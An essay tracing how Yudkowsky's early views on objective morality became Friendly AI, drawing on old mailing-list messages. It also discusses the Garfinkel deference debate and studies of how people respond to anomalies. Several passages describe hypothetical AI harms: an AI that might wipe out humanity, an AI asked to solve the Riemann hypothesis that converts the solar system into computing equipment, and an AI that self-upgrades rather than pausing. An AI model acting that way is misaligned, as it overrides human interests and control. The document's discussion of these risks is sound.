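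By March 2000 the suggestions had a settled purpose. Yudkowsky was arguing with a member called den Otter, who would rather upload himself than live under a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for civilisation and stop its inhabitants from harming one another. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, explained that his suggestions would provide a "maximally happy scenario for the human species" if the AI failed to discover other motivations. In that event his scenario would not be objectively worse than any other. If nothing is right, respecting people's wishes is neither right nor wrong, so an AI may as well do it.

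In the same message he agreed with den Otter that an AI's motivations were "a coinflip", and that it might be nice or might wipe everyone out. This is hard to reconcile with *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in which he recalls forming his attitudes on the assumption that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". He may have been describing a feeling that persisted despite his stated opinions. He still believed that a mind above some level of intelligence could see the objectively correct moral decisions, and that he and den Otter would agree with its reasoning if they were smart enough.

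Yudkowsky had also noticed the conflict of interest that the 2008 post treats as new. He wrote that he and den Otter were "fundamentally and mortally opposed", because den Otter would regard the discovery of an objective meaning as bad and he would regard it as good. Fortunately, he added, neither of them had any influence on how it would turn out. He had considered having the AI pause before it could discover such a meaning, upload everyone, and give them a couple of thousand subjective millennia to enjoy themselves. He rejected the plan because an AI unsure whether to pause would reason that it should upgrade itself a little further to find out.

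The messages don't quite match what the post says about Brian Atkins. Yudkowsky remembers justifying the work by thinking of Atkins as the Singularity Institute's funder. But Yudkowsky's signature in March 2000 lists the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, not the Singularity Institute, which appears in his September messages. A signature is weak evidence, and Atkins may well be the reason Yudkowsky carried on, but the idea of a default seems to have come first.

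On September 6, Yudkowsky (2000) described the new position to other members in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*. He wrote that his goal system now specified what to do whether or not objective morality exists. An AI would keep its initial suggestions until it had something better. It wouldn't discard them merely because it noticed that they lacked an ultimate justification, but it would if it found an objective morality. People would therefore be safe if the AI found no objective morality, but if it found one, their safety would depend on the AI being moral automatically.

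On 14 September, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the change in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*. Unlike two years earlier, he now believed that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there is no meaning of life. He had changed his own goals in the same way. While he thought interim goals were enough, he would have professed no others. Because he had moved to a "split-case scenario", with one part for objective morality and one for subjective morality, he thought an AI could do so too. He took confidence from this match between his own mind and the one he meant to build. That seems a poor reason for confidence, since his mind had come with human preferences that he had not needed to program.

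The messages support the most distinctive part of his recollection, that he added Friendly AI as a patch in case there was no objective morality and kept the rest of the theory. They also support 2000 as the year he adopted it, though the first tentative version dates from five weeks before that year began. They don't support the impression that the question came to him as "one tiny lonely thought", because Bostrom, Fabulich and Finney had all publicly asked him some form of it, and Bostrom had suggested the patch.

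None of this proves that they changed his mind. The evidence is strongest for Finney, because Yudkowsky first suggested a default in a reply to him. But that reply is about how an AI would handle an unachievable goal, and it doesn't address Finney's remark that people might oppose the project. Yudkowsky could have forgotten Bostrom's message by 2000, remembered the argument but not its source, or thought of the argument again when he was readier to take it seriously. A mailing list archive contains only what people chose to send, and until at least March 1999 Yudkowsky was signing messages with a disclaimer that he wasn't telling readers everything he thought he knew.

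### What he conceded, and when

On 6 November 2000, in *Re: AI safeguards*, Yudkowsky (2000) told a member called Spike that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". He said he had since got over this and could now describe the problem strictly in terms of cause and effect.

In the series, Eliezer2001 still refuses to admit that Eliezer1997 was mistaken in any important sense. This seems too harsh on Eliezer2001, who had stopped assuming objective morality by default, when it was the central assumption of the old theory. But dropping a default assumption is weaker than calling it false, and "cavalier" is a mild word for a plan that might have killed everybody. He had given up the premise without reexamining what he had built on it.

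A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* also thought that the change had mostly happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when his work on Friendly AI came out in late 2000 or early 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is dated 15 June 2001, though earlier drafts had circulated. It is almost a whole book on the subject, and it describes the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI covers every AI that can make plans in the real world, however advanced it becomes. He rules out solutions that rely on the AI being stupid or holding false beliefs, because they fail as the AI improves.

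In 1998 Yudkowsky said that it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind. In 2001 he wanted an AI that would keep doing the friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong, and that could adopt a better philosophy than theirs while still "not killing off humans and so on". He kept the old theory's hope that an AI would correct its makers' moral mistakes, but added a limit on where those corrections may lead.

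He also discusses a sceptic's example in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, turns the solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity in the process. He replies that everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, can see that this is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand the mental machinery behind that judgement, he suggests, its design might need no compromises. But an AI could understand why people would hate the outcome and still go ahead, as Bostrom had pointed out in 1998. Much of the book is about how to design an AI's goals, so Yudkowsky plainly didn't think understanding would be enough. Still, he was discussing an example much like the paperclips a year before the awakening he dates to 2002, and it didn't have the same effect.

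The table of contents supports his account of his strategy. In the policy chapter, he marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus. He had changed his mind about what an AI needed before he changed it about whether people should hurry.

### Garfinkel's case for less deference

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel cited other early mistakes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel considers two of these mistakes fairly clear-cut. Up to at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans by 2020, and probably around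 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also gives some more disputable examples, such as Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that a small team with little computing power might suddenly produce a world-changing AI.

Garfinkel had read Yudkowsky's confessions about the years before 2003 and thought they missed the point, because they explain why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI but don't address his habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. That seems a fair reading of the series, since someone can renounce a belief in great detail and still hold their new beliefs with the same certainty.

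Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that breaking new ground is much harder than forecasting next year's events, so people who attempt it should be expected to have mixed track records. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky's had been among the best. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions now. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. If the risk is under 50%, such work keeps more than half its value.

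Garfinkel later accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the post had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's poor predictions against his long experience and so had not supported its main claim about deference. Garfinkel also regretted calling the examples cherry-picked without explaining how they were chosen. Garfinkel still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and rejected the comparison of the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high-school essay, because few teenagers conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it. One commenter thought this counted in Yudkowsky's favour, since holding such a belief and doing nothing about it would be worse.

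Another commenter objected to Garfinkel's claim that the pattern held "at each stage" of Yudkowsky's career, because the two clear examples both came from the same very early stage. The mailing-list messages don't resolve that objection, since they come from the same years, but they do show Yudkowsky changing his mind, which a list of failed forecasts leaves out. In 1998 he heard a good argument against his position and gave the alternative a 1% chance. Within two years he had adopted a version of that alternative and told the list so. On that evidence, Ngo's advice to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously but discount his certainty would have worked quite well for a reader of the list who also read Bostrom.

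## What experiments and forecasting studies say about small anomalies

Readers generally take the post as advice to notice faint confusion and follow it up. Yudkowsky had given the same advice a year earlier in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), which describes an exchange in an online chatroom. Someone there said that a friend with sudden chest pains had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and the pains were now getting worse. Yudkowsky was confused, because he had read that ambulance crews always had to take such callers to hospital, for fear of lawsuits. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and they had been right every time. He told the chatroom that if the paramedics said it was nothing, it must be nothing, though the explanation "felt a little forced". The man later reported that his friend had made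 the whole thing up.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can explain any outcome equally well knows nothing. He thinks that when his explanation felt forced, he should have taken it as a sign that either his picture of the world or the story was wrong. People can use this feeling to notice that two things don't fit, but not to decide which one to give up. In the chatroom, his picture was right and the story was false, whereas in 2000 the objection was sound and his theory was wrong.

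He may not have reasoned badly in the chatroom. Strangers have little reason to invent a medical emergency, and ambulance crews sometimes make mistakes.

### Trick playing cards

In the classic experiment on noticing what doesn't fit, described in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each. Between one and four of the cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

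On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but at one second they still failed on about one trick card in ten. All but one of the students reported a trick card as an ordinary one at some point, and one student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Some compromised and saw a red spade as purple or brown, or as black in red light.

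Some students said that something was wrong with a card before they could say what it was. Six of them noticed that the hearts or spades were pointing the wrong way for the suit they had named, and four of the six went on to recognise the card. This is much like Yudkowsky's forced feeling, and it suggests that people can register a misfit before they understand it. But fairly often, a student who had the feeling then lost track of the card altogether.

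Students recognized trick cards much faster after seeing other trick cards. They needed 360 milliseconds if a trick card was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already seen one trick card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help. Bruner and Postman admit that their design makes it hard to separate practice from expectation, but the results give some reason to think that people get better at spotting anomalies once they know that anomalies occur.

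They concluded that people resist seeing the unexpected. The delay alone doesn't establish this, since an unfamiliar card might take longer to identify. In *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*, Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment and called their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists theirs as the only replication of *On the Perception of Incongruity* and records the outcome as mixed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people resist anomalies, and misreading a card for a tenth of a second is very different from defending a theory for years.

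### Changing the edges of a theory

People who notice an anomaly can still keep their theory. *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) lists seven ways to respond to an anomaly, with examples of each.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | After the development of thermodynamics, scientists stopped mentioning reports that hot water freezes faster than cold |
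| Reject the data | Two pupils who saw a heavy and a light block land together decided that the difference was too small to see |
| Exclude the data from the theory | Nineteenth-century theorists treated Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, as some other field's problem |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Ampère set aside one of his own experimental results for over two years |
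| Reinterpret the data | A child who expected a balance to tip like a seesaw said it stayed level because both weights were light |
| Change the edges of the theory | An opponent of Galileo said that the moon's mountains were inside a transparent crystal sphere |
| Change the theory | Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen |

In a 1993 paper, Chinn and Brewer describe the first six as ways of protecting the old theory. The fallback morality is an example of the sixth. Galileo's opponent admitted that he saw mountains through the telescope, but the crystal sphere let him go on believing that the moon was perfectly round. In the same way, the fallback let Yudkowsky go on believing in automatic morality. His "obvious dodge" was closer to reinterpretation, because he accepted that people had preferences and kept the theory unchanged.

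Keeping a theory's main claims and changing a lesser assumption is sometimes reasonable. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. From that assumption they could work out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. By contrast, nobody could look for a perfectly transparent sphere, and adding a fallback morality gave Yudkowsky no new way to find out whether the rest of his theory was true.

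Chinn and Brewer also tested how firmly people hold a well-supported theory. They gave 54 undergraduates a text arguing that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Some read five pages with many kinds of evidence. The others read about only one kind, an unusually high concentration of the metal iridium in clay from that time. All then read two pieces of evidence against the theory and an account of a rival theory that volcanoes caused the extinction. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who had read the long text still rated the meteor theory at 7.2 and the volcano theory at 4.3. The others rated the meteor theory at 4.5 and the volcano theory at 6.1.

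The two groups differed less in how they treated the contrary evidence, which both rejected more than half the time. Students with the long text changed their theory in 23% of cases, and those with the short text in 39%. Some of this resistance was reasonable, because the students with the long text had read better evidence for the meteor. The published tally includes no changes to the edges of a theory, so it doesn't show how common Yudkowsky's response is. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, later found general support for their list of responses and added an eighth, saying that one is unsure whether the data are valid.

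### Unexpected results in the laboratory

Students in an experiment have little at stake and no way to collect more data. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings, to learn what working scientists do. His *How scientists think* describes four meetings at one of the laboratories, where scientists presented 22 expected results and 18 unexpected ones. The unexpected results led to 176 exchanges with colleagues, about ten per result, and the expected ones led to 23, about one per result. Ten of the unexpected results contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those led to new hypotheses.

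Baker's thesis *How Scientists Reason* (1994), which Dunbar supervised, reports the same pattern at four meetings of an immunology laboratory, though these may be the same four meetings. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers and a physicist for 68 minutes in all as they analysed their own data. The scientists returned to anomalies more than three times as often as to things they had expected.

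Scientists can pay attention to an anomaly without believing it. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, covers 417 results from twelve meetings at three laboratories. Of these, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions, and for 196 of those the scientists first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of the 223, and 84 occurred again. The scientists then began to take the results seriously, and offered 51 theoretical explanations and only 33 that blamed the method.

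This seems sensible. Experiments often go wrong, so a single odd result is weak evidence against a good theory, and repeating the experiment helps show whether the result is real. In *I Defy the Data*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that scientists should be able to say openly that they don't believe a result, and should make repeating the experiment a high priority.

Fugelsang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 32 volunteers who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. When they had read that the pill had no plausible way of working, they gave less weight to strong evidence that it worked. This bias shrank as they saw more cases, up to 40.

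Different people raising the same objection to a moral theory is somewhat like repeating an experiment. By the end of 1999, three members of the Extropians list had raised some form of the objection with Yudkowsky. They could read one another's messages, so this is weaker evidence than three independent experiments. Still, a biologist who got the same odd result three times would probably have stopped attributing it to faulty equipment.

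Dunbar found one situation in which scientists ignored surprises, which was early in a project, when a result contradicted only a secondary assumption they had made to get the experiment working. If the result contradicted a central assumption of their field, they paid attention at once. Late in a project, they paid attention in both cases. This rule is useful to people who can tell which assumption is in trouble. Yudkowsky's objection threatened a central assumption, but he thought he had found a small hole.

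### Forecasters who change their minds in small steps

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky writes that admitting one huge mistake is far more efficient than admitting many little ones. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), probably the largest study of how people revise real forecasts, seems to suggest the opposite. It analysed 515 people who answered questions about world politics in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They gave probabilities, which they could change until a question closed.

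The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = 2(1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters by how often they changed their forecasts and by how much. The average scores, where lower is better, were:

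| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent changes | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent changes | 0.394 | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Those who made frequent changes started out no more accurate than anyone else but ended up more accurate. Those who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse.

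So small steps are largely a sign of a good starting point, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling people to take them. They recalculated the final forecasts as if everyone had taken smaller or larger steps. Smaller steps would have made the scores up to 4% worse, while steps 20% to 30% larger would have made them about 0.3% better. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger steps. Someone who starts from a badly mistaken theory, as Yudkowsky did, has to change their view much more.

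In another essay at Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky advises people to lower their confidence a little when some evidence goes against a belief, and then to wait for more. He makes an exception for exact theories, which are in trouble if they fail even once. His early claim that *nobody* had a legitimate reason to oppose his project was of this kind, since a single counterexample was enough to refute it.

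The tournament also differed from his situation because the forecasters had no plans that depended on their answers. Someone with such a plan has to work out whether it still makes sense when their opinion changes, and even a small change can reverse the answer. In the earlier table comparing building a superintelligence with waiting, lowering the probability that life has meaning from 99% to 90% made waiting the better choice, though that change is less than half the size of the average update in the tournament.

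A broken assumption also affects everything that depends on it. Suppose someone thinks a hasty AI project has a 90% chance of turning out well if every superintelligence is moral, and a 10% chance otherwise. If they are 95% sure of automatic morality, the project's overall chance is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If their confidence in automatic morality falls to 5%, the overall chance falls to 14%, and they also have to revise the other beliefs that depend on it. Going from 86% to 80% and waiting for more evidence would be a serious underreaction.

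The forecasting results are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's advice, because people can change their probabilities in small steps and still rethink their plans completely when one of those steps makes a difference. But Atanasov and colleagues didn't study plans, so their results don't show that his advice about plans is right. They also caution that the results may not apply in fields where large shifts are much more common, such as drug trials.

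A long series of small changes in one direction can be a warning sign, since people who can see where their opinion is heading should already have moved there. But it doesn't prove a mistake. Someone who gives a government a 30% chance of falling by December will usually lower the figure week by week as nothing happens, and each step may be correct.

### Why one success is weak evidence

Following up the objection turned out well for Yudkowsky, but that is little evidence of how often following up small objections helps. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Yudkowsky knew by 2008 that this objection had begun to undo his early belief. That makes it easy to pick out as the important one, but hard to judge how it compared in 2000 with the other unresolved questions in his thinking.

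People are also bad at remembering how their ideas developed. Dunbar relied on recordings partly because the scientists often couldn't remember the steps that had led them to a concept. In interviews after a meeting, they rarely remembered the analogies they had come up with during it. Yudkowsky wrote his account about eight years after the event, and the old messages show that he had met versions of the objection before he remembers thinking of it. He introduces the chatroom story with a warning that his memory of it is fuzzy.

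Memoirs seldom include anomalies that led nowhere, but the laboratory recordings did. Of the 154 surprising results that the biologists followed up, 70 did not occur again. A collection of stories about great discoveries would leave out all 70, along with the people who followed a small doubt into a worse theory and the people who ignored one and came to no harm. Nobody can tell from Yudkowsky's story whether his advice is good in general without knowing how common these cases are.

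### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the advice depends on. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that checking an anomaly takes one day, that missing a deep error costs 200 days of wasted work, and that a check always finds the error if there is one. Let q be the share of anomalies that come from a deep error. Ignoring an anomaly then costs 200q days on average, and checking it costs 1 day, so checking pays when

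200q > 1, or q > 1/200

Suppose ten out of 1,000 anomalies are serious. Checking all 1,000 takes 1,000 days and saves 2,000 days. If only two are serious, checking still takes 1,000 days but saves 400.

In the laboratories, scientists eventually gave theoretical explanations for at least 51 of the 223 unexpected results, or 23%. This is far more than 1 in 200, but a theoretical explanation need not involve a deep error. These were also definite results that contradicted an expert's prediction. It would be much harder to get a similar figure for arguments that only feel a little forced, because people rarely write such feelings down.

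The assumption that a check always finds the error is especially doubtful here, because Yudkowsky investigated the objection and the deeper mistake still survived for about two more years. If a check finds a deep error with probability d, checking is worthwhile only when q > 1/(200d). With a one-in-ten chance of finding the error, more than 1 anomaly in 20 would have to be serious. If each check took 20 days and always worked, the threshold would be 1 in 10. Yudkowsky did not know in 2000 how long his check would take.

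Higher stakes, however, justify checking more doubts. If a missed error could kill everyone, almost any doubt is worth a day's work, but nobody has time to check them all. It makes sense to start with doubts that are easy to check, or that concern an assumption much else depends on. The objection of 2000 was not easy to check, but it concerned the argument Yudkowsky was using to justify his whole project.
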